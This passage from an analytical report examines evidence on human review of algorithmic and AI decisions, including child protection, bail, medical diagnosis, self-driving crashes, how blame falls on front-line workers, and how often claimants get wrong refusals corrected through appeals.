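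Legal constraints prevented the researchers from letting the tool decide any cases alone, so they simulated its decisions. They ranked the children in the control group by score and assumed that the tool would select the top 30% for investigation. Where this matched the workers' decision, the outcome was already known. Where the workers had investigated a child the tool would not have selected, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the tool. For children only the tool would have selected, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigation.

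Under realistic assumptions, workers with the score were still slightly better at preventing harm than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The simulation therefore gives no good reason to remove the workers. Relying on the tool alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it, and there was no sign that these extra investigations would have prevented more harm.

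Grimon and Mills also considered a rule requiring teams to investigate the highest-scoring children. Teams without access to the score did not investigate some children who scored 20 and later came to serious harm. Teams with the score already investigated many of these children, so the rule would have added little besides more investigations. State law also limits such a rule. Workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history with the agency, and they should not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation falls outside the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

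### Bail judges who override

The evidence from bail judges is much less encouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. A tool gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Because the tool recommended release much more often, these overrides produced about 100 harsher and 86 more lenient decisions per 1,000 defendants.

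A judge who overrides the tool may predict behaviour well but want to release fewer people than the tool's designers did. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 80% whom the tool scored as least risky. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could use the records of judges who released nearly everyone with a given score to estimate how jailed defendants with that score would have behaved if released.

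About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

These errors harm defendants as well as the public, because each mistaken release is matched by a mistaken detention. If judges release 830 of 1,000 defendants, an extra 2.4 points means that about 20 more of those released miss court or face a new arrest. If the tool had chosen the 830, those 20 people would have been in jail, and 20 others who would have attended court and not been arrested again would have been free.

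The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to events unrelated to the case. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. A court would struggle to reserve overrides for the better judges, though, because estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them reliably.

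These results depend on the assumption that judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, as the law required. A judge with other aims might look unskilled by this measure. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that other aims explain the results.

The judges also had less to work with than the Colorado teams. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that contained the tool's recommendation, the data behind it and a few additional facts. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges typically asked the defendant nothing. The social workers had a detailed new allegation that the tool ignored, and colleagues to discuss it with. This may explain part of the difference in results, but the two studies also made different comparisons,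 so both findings could hold in the same place. The clearest finding in Colorado is that people with a tool did better than people without one, while in the bail study people with a tool did worse than the tool would have done by itself.

### Experiments across many tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone in each experiment, the person or the AI.

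The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. The researchers illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
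|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks the AI got 27 of every 100 cases wrong. In the bird task, people corrected at least 17 of those errors, and more if they also introduced any new ones. In the hotel review task, they introduced four more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers are least reliable on tasks that an organisation's staff do badly, which are the tasks where it has the most reason to use AI.

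Newer AI has not changed this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

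In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons or confidence level made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained itself. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both attempted the whole task. These comparisons are exploratory because the experiments with explanations or divided work may have differed from the others in other ways. Most of the experiments measured average performance, which does not show whether the remaining errors fall on claimants or taxpayers.

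### Medicine when the AI is the better diagnostician

In October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

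The comparison is limited because the physicians in the study were generalists, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, as TechCrunch pointed out. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and did not establish whether patients would fare better. A hospital study is to follow. Testing patient outcomes matters because, in the Kenyan trial, AI Consult caught real mistakes but made no significant difference to how often treatment failed.

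Even so, the results weaken the case for letting a generalist overrule such a system whenever the two disagree. For overrides to help on balance when the system is right 83% of the time, the doctor must be about five times as likely to reverse a wrong diagnosis as a correct one. A doctor who solves about a third of these cases may struggle to do that. A bad override would harm the patient, who would otherwise have received the right diagnosis.

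Doctors can still improve diagnoses if someone combines their independent answers with the AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic cases, in which groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. The people and the AI made different errors, which partly cancelled out. The answers must be independent because a doctor who has already seen the AI's diagnosis may just repeat its error. The benefit may also shrink as the AI improves, because a much less accurate doctor has fewer AI errors to correct and more chances to make a correct answer wrong.

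Besides second-guessing an AI's diagnosis, a doctor can change the information the AI works from or the choice that follows its answer. The doctor might examine the patient, notice that a test result belongs to someone else, or learn that the patient would refuse the recommended surgery. Similarly, the Colorado workers brought in the allegation and the legal rules, which the risk score did not cover.

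Some errors are visible only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a radiologist who corrects one report, a developer who monitors the system's performance over time, and a compliance officer who can order retraining. A radiologist who sees ten scans a day may never notice that the system misses more haemorrhages in one group of patients, but a developer with thousands of results can. By then, the system has already harmed some of those patients.

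### Can a duty of oversight make matters worse?

Many laws and policies treat a human reviewer as a general safeguard. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that staff keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, so the policies offer false reassurance and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems. They also shift responsibility from the agency and the vendor to the front-line worker.

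Suppose an agency's system wrongly refuses 100 of every 1,000 valid claims. Legislators might well reject a proposal to let it decide alone. The agency instead adds a reviewer, who catches ten of the 100 errors, and tells legislators that a person makes every decision. If that persuades them to approve the system, 90 of every 1,000 valid claims are still wrongly refused, and the promise of review has exposed more people to these errors when they might otherwise have had a better process.

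Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will also apply from December 2027, is more specific than many of the policies that Green criticises. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that deploy these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

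Article 14 also requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second check could prevent a wrongful arrest, but only if the two people do not share the same bias. Two officers who each see a high-confidence match may both accept it.

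Article 14 addresses a reviewer's understanding and authority. It sets no minimum for the time reviewers spend on each case or the share of errors they catch. Its provision on automation bias calls for awareness of that bias, but the consulting experiment suggests that awareness alone may achieve little.

Other scholars accept much of Green's evidence but think that better institutions could make oversight work. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2024) argues that the rules should assume that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and should subject them to checks of their own. Gaube and colleagues warn against an illusion of control, in which reviewers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They propose dividing oversight between people who check individual outputs, people who monitor the whole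 system and people who enforce the rules.

There is also evidence that reviewers sometimes catch errors in real use. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied a period when a technical fault gave staff in Allegheny County some incorrect child-protection scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. This finding and the Colorado trial are evidence against the claim that human review always fails.

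The Colorado trial is still compatible with Green's proposal, which would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that the system suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then review and reject the plan. The trial is the kind of evidence that such a rule would require. A county that adopted a similar tool but gave staff less information or less time for discussion could not assume the same results.

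A deploying organisation could gather some of this evidence cheaply by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, some with a wrong AI output and some with a correct one, and counting how many of each the reviewers reverse. That would give it estimates of c and w to compare with the system's own error rate. It would have to repeat the test after each major update, because a better system needs a more discerning reviewer. It would also have to build the test cases from complete records, or the test would miss the errors that arise when a tool leaves out the decisive document.

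## How blame falls on the front-line worker

The person affected by a wrong decision usually bears the material loss, but the worker nearest the event often takes the blame, through criticism, discipline or prosecution. Shifting one of these burdens does not shift the other. For example, an agency can compensate a claimant without blaming the caseworker, and dismissing the caseworker does not help the claimant pay rent.

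*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six American welfare systems by material loss alone, on a scale from systems that absorb the cost of errors to systems that leave it to the recipient. The study argues that a system's position depends on institutional design rather than on the type of model. Institutions also influence who takes the blame, but through different rules.

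### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who are blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it, to the crumple zone of a car. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the person who absorbs the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a critical water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found deeper problems but still wrote that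 the accident would have been minor without human failures. Managers had kept the reactor running even though they had known for weeks about a clogging pipe.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the automation handed control to the pilots, one of whom raised the nose until the plane stalled. The pilots needed to lower the nose, but the plane's angle was by then so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. The warning sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had started replacing them on other planes, but not yet on this one.

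Elish argues that the certification rules also steered blame towards the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. So if the handover itself causes a crash, only the pilot counts as having failed.

Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but argues that they received more of the blame than their share of control justified. This does not always happen. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered none. The lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not have known about the fault, and because the accidents became public only after investigators had spent months tracing the cause.

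These are a few selected accidents, judged largely through American press coverage, so they cannot show how often operators take undue blame. But research on industrial disasters supports the underlying idea. Kroll, Smart and colleagues point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that accidents can happen when every component works to specification. In such cases, searching for the person who failed may leave the cause in place.

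### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to monitor it and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down until just before the impact. Within days, as Elish recounts, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

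Uber had controlled much of what went wrong. In its final report in 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian because it had no means of treating someone outside a crossing as one. The Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but it did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Uber had also cut the staff in each test car from two to one, and it seldom checked whether drivers were watching the road.

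| Party | What it controlled | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | The software, the Volvo's braking, staffing and supervision | Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges; Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family |
| The safety driver | Whether to watch the road and brake | A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020; the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation |
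| Arizona | The conditions for testing on public roads | No prosecution |

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. They listed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Police believed that the driver had been streaming a television programme, which the defence disputed. If the police were right, the driver deserves some blame on almost any view. But Uber had designed a job that required someone to stare at a road for hours while the car drove itself, and only the driver was prosecuted.

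### Why agreeing is safer than disagreeing

Few office workers risk prosecution, but fear of blame can still influence their decisions. An unnamed Dutch city gives caseworkers a tool called Avola to help assess welfare claims. Avola applies eligibility rules that people have translated into software, and a caseworker makes the final decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined the tool with eight people from the city, its ombudsman's office and civil-society groups.

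One participant, a legal adviser, doubted that caseworkers were as free to disagree with Avola as the city's public description implied. She suggested that they might lack the time, and might have to justify each departure in a written report for quality-control staff to check. The researchers did not observe caseworkers at work, so this remains an informed suspicion. Similar rules do exist elsewhere. Allegheny County, for example, required a supervisor to approve some overrides.

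In 2023, the news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth, expected staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. The company said the tool did not make coverage decisions, but under such a target, an employee who thinks a patient needs another week risks their job by saying so.

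The effect on claimants follows from a variant of the earlier threshold formula. Suppose the tool recommends a refusal, and let q be the probability that the refusal is wrong. If the caseworker departs from the recommendation, writing the justification costs j, and a mistaken departure brings trouble worth D. Following a wrong recommendation brings trouble worth L. Departing has an expected cost of j + (1 − q)D and following has an expected cost of qL, so a caseworker who considers only these costs departs when:

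q > (j + D) / (L + D)

Suppose a caseworker needs one hour to justify departing from the AI's recommendation, and faces ten hours of trouble after a mistaken departure but two after a mistaken agreement. The caseworker will then depart from a recommended refusal only when it is more than 11/12, or 92%, likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, where a wrongful refusal cost 4,000 and a wrongful payment 1,000, the agency should pay any claim that is more than 20% likely to be valid. The caseworker therefore lets the AI's refusal stand on every claim that is between 20% and 92% likely to be valid, although the agency should pay all of them. For 100 such claims, each 50% likely to be valid, the refusals would cost the claimants 200,000 on average, whereas paying all 100 would cost the agency 50,000.

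Abolishing the written justification would lower the caseworker's threshold only to 83%, because most of the pressure comes from the unequal blame. To lower it further, to 20%, the agency would have to blame caseworkers four times as heavily for wrongly agreeing to a refusal as for wrongly reversing one. Real caseworkers also care about claimants and professional standards, so some will resist the pressure, but they will be worse off for doing so.

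Discouraging workers from overriding a tool can be sensible when overrides do more harm than good, as they did among most of the bail judges. To discourage bad overrides without passing more errors on to claimants, an agency could require written reasons only when a caseworker overrides the tool to refuse a claim.

An agency also has trouble spotting cases where a caseworker wrongly accepts a tool's recommendation, because they look like routine work and only a departure produces a report for someone to check. De Troya and colleagues describe how a tool might recommend a refusal because of an out-of-date record, and how a caseworker might accept it, believing that the software simply applies the law. If the claimant complains, the complaint may go back to the same caseworker. The city's own assessment did not track error rates and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached".

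Rotterdam also uses a tool called Avola from the same supplier. *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, the tool's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, acknowledges that wrong advice could lead an employee to refuse benefits to a vulnerable person. It attributes any incorrect advice to incorrect information, on the grounds that the city systematically checks the calculation rules. On that account, an error must come from the claimant who supplied the information or the employee who checked it, not from a mistake in turning the law into software.

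### Feeling responsible and being held responsible

Software can also limit an overseer's choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of six possible actions available, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility.

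Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so even two options were enough to preserve a sense of responsibility. Participants with one option could still refuse it, but across all the groups, people rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

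The one-option group also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine situations, because the AI always left the right answer available. An organisation might improve results by removing the overseer's choice while keeping them nominally responsible for the decision. Faas and colleagues warn that such a person could become a scapegoat. Their participants were not professional overseers, and nobody could be hurt. The study also measured how responsible people felt, rather than how much others blamed them.

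Mock-jury experiments measure how much other people blame the worker. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient came to harm. The stories varied in whether an AI recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and whether the doctor followed the advice. Participants judged whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. They viewed doctors who gave the standard dose on the AI's advice more favourably than doctors who rejected that advice. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors who gave the standard dose instead got no comparable protection.

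Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
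| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every condition. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what the radiologist missed, but not significantly more leniently when the AI had missed it too. In the brain-bleed case, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49% when participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. Without that information, jurors may assume that a sensible doctor would always have believed the AI.

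A radiologist who expects such a jury has a reason to confirm doubtful findings, and patients then undergo unnecessary scans and biopsies. In a benefits office, the safe choice may be to confirm a refusal. However, participants in both experiments read short cases and did not hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. The results show how people tend to assign blame, but they cannot predict the outcome of a real malpractice trial.

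### Two ways for the law to divide blame

In August 2025, a Florida jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found a driver 67% responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33%. The driver, George McGee, was using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

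According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The first two awards total $42.6 million, which is Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million in losses. McGee had settled separately.

Punitive damages require serious wrongdoing. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, argues that they are inappropriate in this case. It stresses that the plaintiffs relied only on strict liability, under which a maker can owe compensation for a defective product without having been at fault. It also argues that Tesla met industry standards, worked to reduce misuse, and warned drivers to pay attention, and that the jury assigned most of the fault to McGee. By that argument,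 a maker could escape punishment partly by showing that its customer was more to blame.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which covers the Chamber's own brief for Tesla, listed the appeal as pending when last updated in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. The reduced punitive award would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

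Splitting blame by percentage lets a jury recognise that both the driver and the maker could have prevented a death. But the verdict comes years later, after costly litigation, and drivers cannot know in advance how much blame they will bear.

British law settles much of the question of blame before an accident happens. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control a car but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. With some exceptions, that person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. Every authorised car must also have an organisation that answers for how it drives, as SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains, and a public register will identify that organisation. Under a 2018 law, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*,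 insurers compensate the victims of accidents involving automated vehicles, so an injured person need not wait for a court to decide who is to blame.

The immunity did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and the government later said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. How well it protects people therefore depends largely on whether that period is long enough for someone who has been reading or resting, the same handover problem Elish describes in aviation.

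The Act would not have protected the people in either American crash. It covers only cars that the authorities have approved as safe to drive themselves without a person monitoring them. Uber's test car needed a safety driver, and Autopilot requires the driver's constant attention. The clearest legal protection therefore goes to people who don't have to monitor the car, while those who must catch an unreliable system's mistakes remain exposed to blame.

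### Does sparing workers weaken care?

One objection to protecting workers is that people who face no consequences may stop paying attention, and some evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an imperfect automated aid. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The professional tennis officials also changed their calls when Hawk-Eye could expose their mistakes.

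These studies support making people explain their decisions, which is much milder than dismissing or prosecuting them. The students could also check the aid against other instruments, so extra effort helped. A caseworker who sees only an incomplete file can't find the missing letter, however much they fear overlooking it.

Harsh blame can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. American aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s through a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Flying has become much safer since then, although many other changes contributed. The EU's directive on platform work takes a related approach by protecting staff from punishment for overriding automated decisions.

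Another reply to the objection is that responsibility should follow control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make a version of this argument about AI agents, which take too many actions for anyone to approve each one. They argue that whoever sets an agent's goals and limits must answer for the harm it does, even without being at fault, because that person had the earlier chance to take precautions. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency should answer for its choice of tool, its caseloads and its rules about disagreeing with the tool.

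This principle does not excuse every front-line worker. The Tempe driver could have watched the road, and McGee could have left his phone on the floor. The principle also gives organisations a reason to give workers control that exists only on paper, since a formal power to override seems to make them responsible. Blame should depend on whether a careful person in the same job, with the same information and time, would probably have caught the error.

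An agency could use the planted test cases described earlier to find out whether a missed error suggests carelessness. If nine in ten reviewers miss a certain kind of planted error, missing a real one is weak evidence of carelessness, and replacing the reviewer will probably not protect the next claimant. The agency has better grounds for asking a reviewer what happened when nine in ten catch that kind of error.

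## Who contests a wrong decision and who cannot

If neither the AI system nor the reviewer catches an error, correcting it usually depends on the person it harmed. The error then stands unless that person learns of the decision, recognises that it is wrong, appeals and wins.

### The chance of correction

For an error against the person, the chance of correction is a product:

P(corrected) = P(learns of it) × P(recognises it as wrong) × P(appeals) × P(wins)

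Each probability applies only to people who got through the previous stage. Suppose 90% of wrongly refused claimants learn of the refusal, 60% of those realise it is wrong, 30% of those appeal, and 80% of those win. The chance that a wrong refusal is corrected is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 13%. A tribunal that found for every wronged claimant who appealed would raise this only to 16%, whereas doubling the share who appeal would raise it to 26%.

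People are less likely to learn of a decision if it is kept secret or the notice is badly delivered. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to detect fraud and wrongly accused thousands of people. It sent many of its notices to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked.

A person who knows the outcome may still not recognise the mistake, because that requires some knowledge of the rules and the evidence behind the decision. The disabled woman in the earlier example knew that the agency had refused her claim, but only an adviser noticed the missing letter. Knowing that AI played a part might suggest what kind of mistake to look for, but Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that fewer than a quarter of American health insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have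 used it.

Illness, detention, paperwork and an unfamiliar language make an appeal harder to start. Fear can also stop people who expect to keep depending on the same caseworker or employer. Others have no legal right to an independent appeal. Privately insured Americans can ask for an outside review if their insurer refuses twice, but federal rules limit this to disputes about medical necessity. Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* cites a study in which medical necessity was the reason for 5% of denials.

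An appeal's chance of success depends partly on the type of error. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) includes a survey of panel members who hear appeals over school places. They broadly agreed that an appeal is especially compelling when the school broke its own admissions rules. In other appeals, the panel must weigh competing considerations, and members may reach different answers in similar cases. A misapplied rule is therefore easier to correct than a poor judgement, even if both do the same harm.

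### Administrative burden

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) divides the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds. Learning costs come from finding out what help exists and who qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and travel. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and loss of control over one's own affairs. Herd and Moynihan argue that these burdens fall hardest on people with the fewest resources, and that politicians sometimes use them to shrink a programme without openly cutting it.

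Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) that closing offices where Americans apply for disability benefits discouraged eligible people more than ineligible ones. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The effect was largest for people with little education and moderately severe conditions. This is evidence against the argument, made by some economists, that some inconvenience is useful because it discourages people who have little need or a weak claim. The study concerns applications, but an appeal makes similar demands on people who have already been refused once.

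The same costs arise in private insurance. In *Rationing by Inconvenience*, Yaver (2024) surveyed 1,340 American adults and interviewed 110 patients, doctors and former insurance executives. Many patients had not appealed because of the learning and psychological costs. Patients who underestimated how often appeals succeed were also less likely to appeal.

### Where correction fails for different people

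The table shows where a challenge to a decision is most likely to fail for each of seven groups. It is based mainly on the groups' legal and practical position, because few organisations publish figures that allow direct comparison.

| Affected person | Likeliest point of failure | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit claimant | Appealing | Illness, paperwork, fear of losing other support |
| Patient | Appealing | Illness, confusion about rights, reliance on a doctor's office |
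| Detainee | Appealing and winning | Little access to lawyers, records or witnesses |
| Migrant | Appealing | Language, fear of the authorities, sometimes no right of appeal |
| Child | Appealing | Dependence on adults, who may be the source of the harm |
| Job applicant | Learning of the decision and recognising the error | The employer gives no reasons and does not mention the software |
| Platform worker | Recognising the error and winning | Vague reasons, weak protection for the self-employed |

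Detention makes it harder to find a lawyer. Ingrid Eagly and Steven Shafer's *A National Study of Access to Counsel in Immigration Court* (2015) examined more than 1.2 million American deportation cases and found that 14% of detained immigrants had a lawyer, compared with about two thirds of those never detained. Criminal defendants have a right to a lawyer, but the lawyer may have very little time. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports caseloads of up to 525 misdemeanours for a public defender in Utah and 1,000 clients in Louisiana.

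A migrant outside the United States may have no one to appeal to, since American courts generally refuse to review a consular officer's visa denial. A child whom social workers wrongly leave in danger cannot appeal in practice either, and parents who have avoided an investigation have no reason to appeal on the child's behalf. Courts can appoint someone to represent a child, but only once a case exists.

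Job applicants may have to infer an error from a pattern of rejections. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. Most applicants see too few rejections from any one system to draw even a tentative conclusion. A delivery driver learns of a suspension as soon as the app stops working, but may not know which complaint or score caused it. Drivers whom the law treats as self-employed generally cannot claim unfair dismissal.

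The evidence supports only a rough ranking of people's chances of getting a wrong decision corrected. Job applicants whom software screens out, and children wrongly left in danger, probably have the lowest chance, because one of the steps needed for a correction almost never happens. Claimants and patients usually receive a decision and have some right to challenge it, so more of them could succeed with help. Detainees and migrants vary too much to rank as groups, since their chances depend heavily on whether they have a lawyer and what the law allows them to contest.

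### The 3.6 million refusals that nobody tested

Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, is one of the few large programmes with published figures on both refusals and appeals. Its insurers decided nearly 53 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and refused 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, or about 470,000, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. The insurers upheld the other 90,000 or so, and about 3.6 million refusals were never appealed.

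The data do not record how the insurer reached each decision, so most of these refusals are not shown to involve AI. In a 2024 survey of large insurers, cited by Mello and colleagues, 37% used AI for prior authorisation. The Medicare figures therefore do not measure AI errors, but they do show how an appeal system works, and AI-assisted refusals have to go through the same system.

Doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win, so the 80.7% overturn rate cannot be projected onto refusals that were never appealed. Doing so would give 2.9 million uncorrected errors in a single year. KFF also points out that some first requests may have lacked the necessary documents, in which case the insurer may have been right both to refuse at first and to approve later. However, the overturn rate could understate the errors among unappealed refusals if the patients with the strongest cases were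 too ill to appeal.

Overturn rates also differ widely between programmes and insurers. In traditional Medicare, appeals overturned 28.7% of the contested prior-authorisation refusals in 2022. Among large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, the rate ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser also had the lowest share of refusals appealed, at 1.6%, although insurers with few appeals should have high overturn rates if appellants simply pick their strongest cases. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors and reviewers may settle more disagreements informally.

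Uncorrected errors would outnumber corrected ones even at an error rate much lower than 80.7%. For simplicity, the table counts every overturned refusal as an error and every upheld one as correct.

| Share of untested refusals that were wrong | Errors left uncorrected | Share of all errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 181,000 | 68% |
| 10.5% | 381,000 | 50% |
| 30% | 1,089,000 | 26% |
| 80.7% | 2,928,000 | 12% |

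The health department's inspector general examined a random sample of requests that Medicare Advantage plans refused in June 2019 and judged that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is close to the break-even point of just over a tenth, but the sample included refusals that patients later appealed, so we can't tell from it which group of errors is larger.

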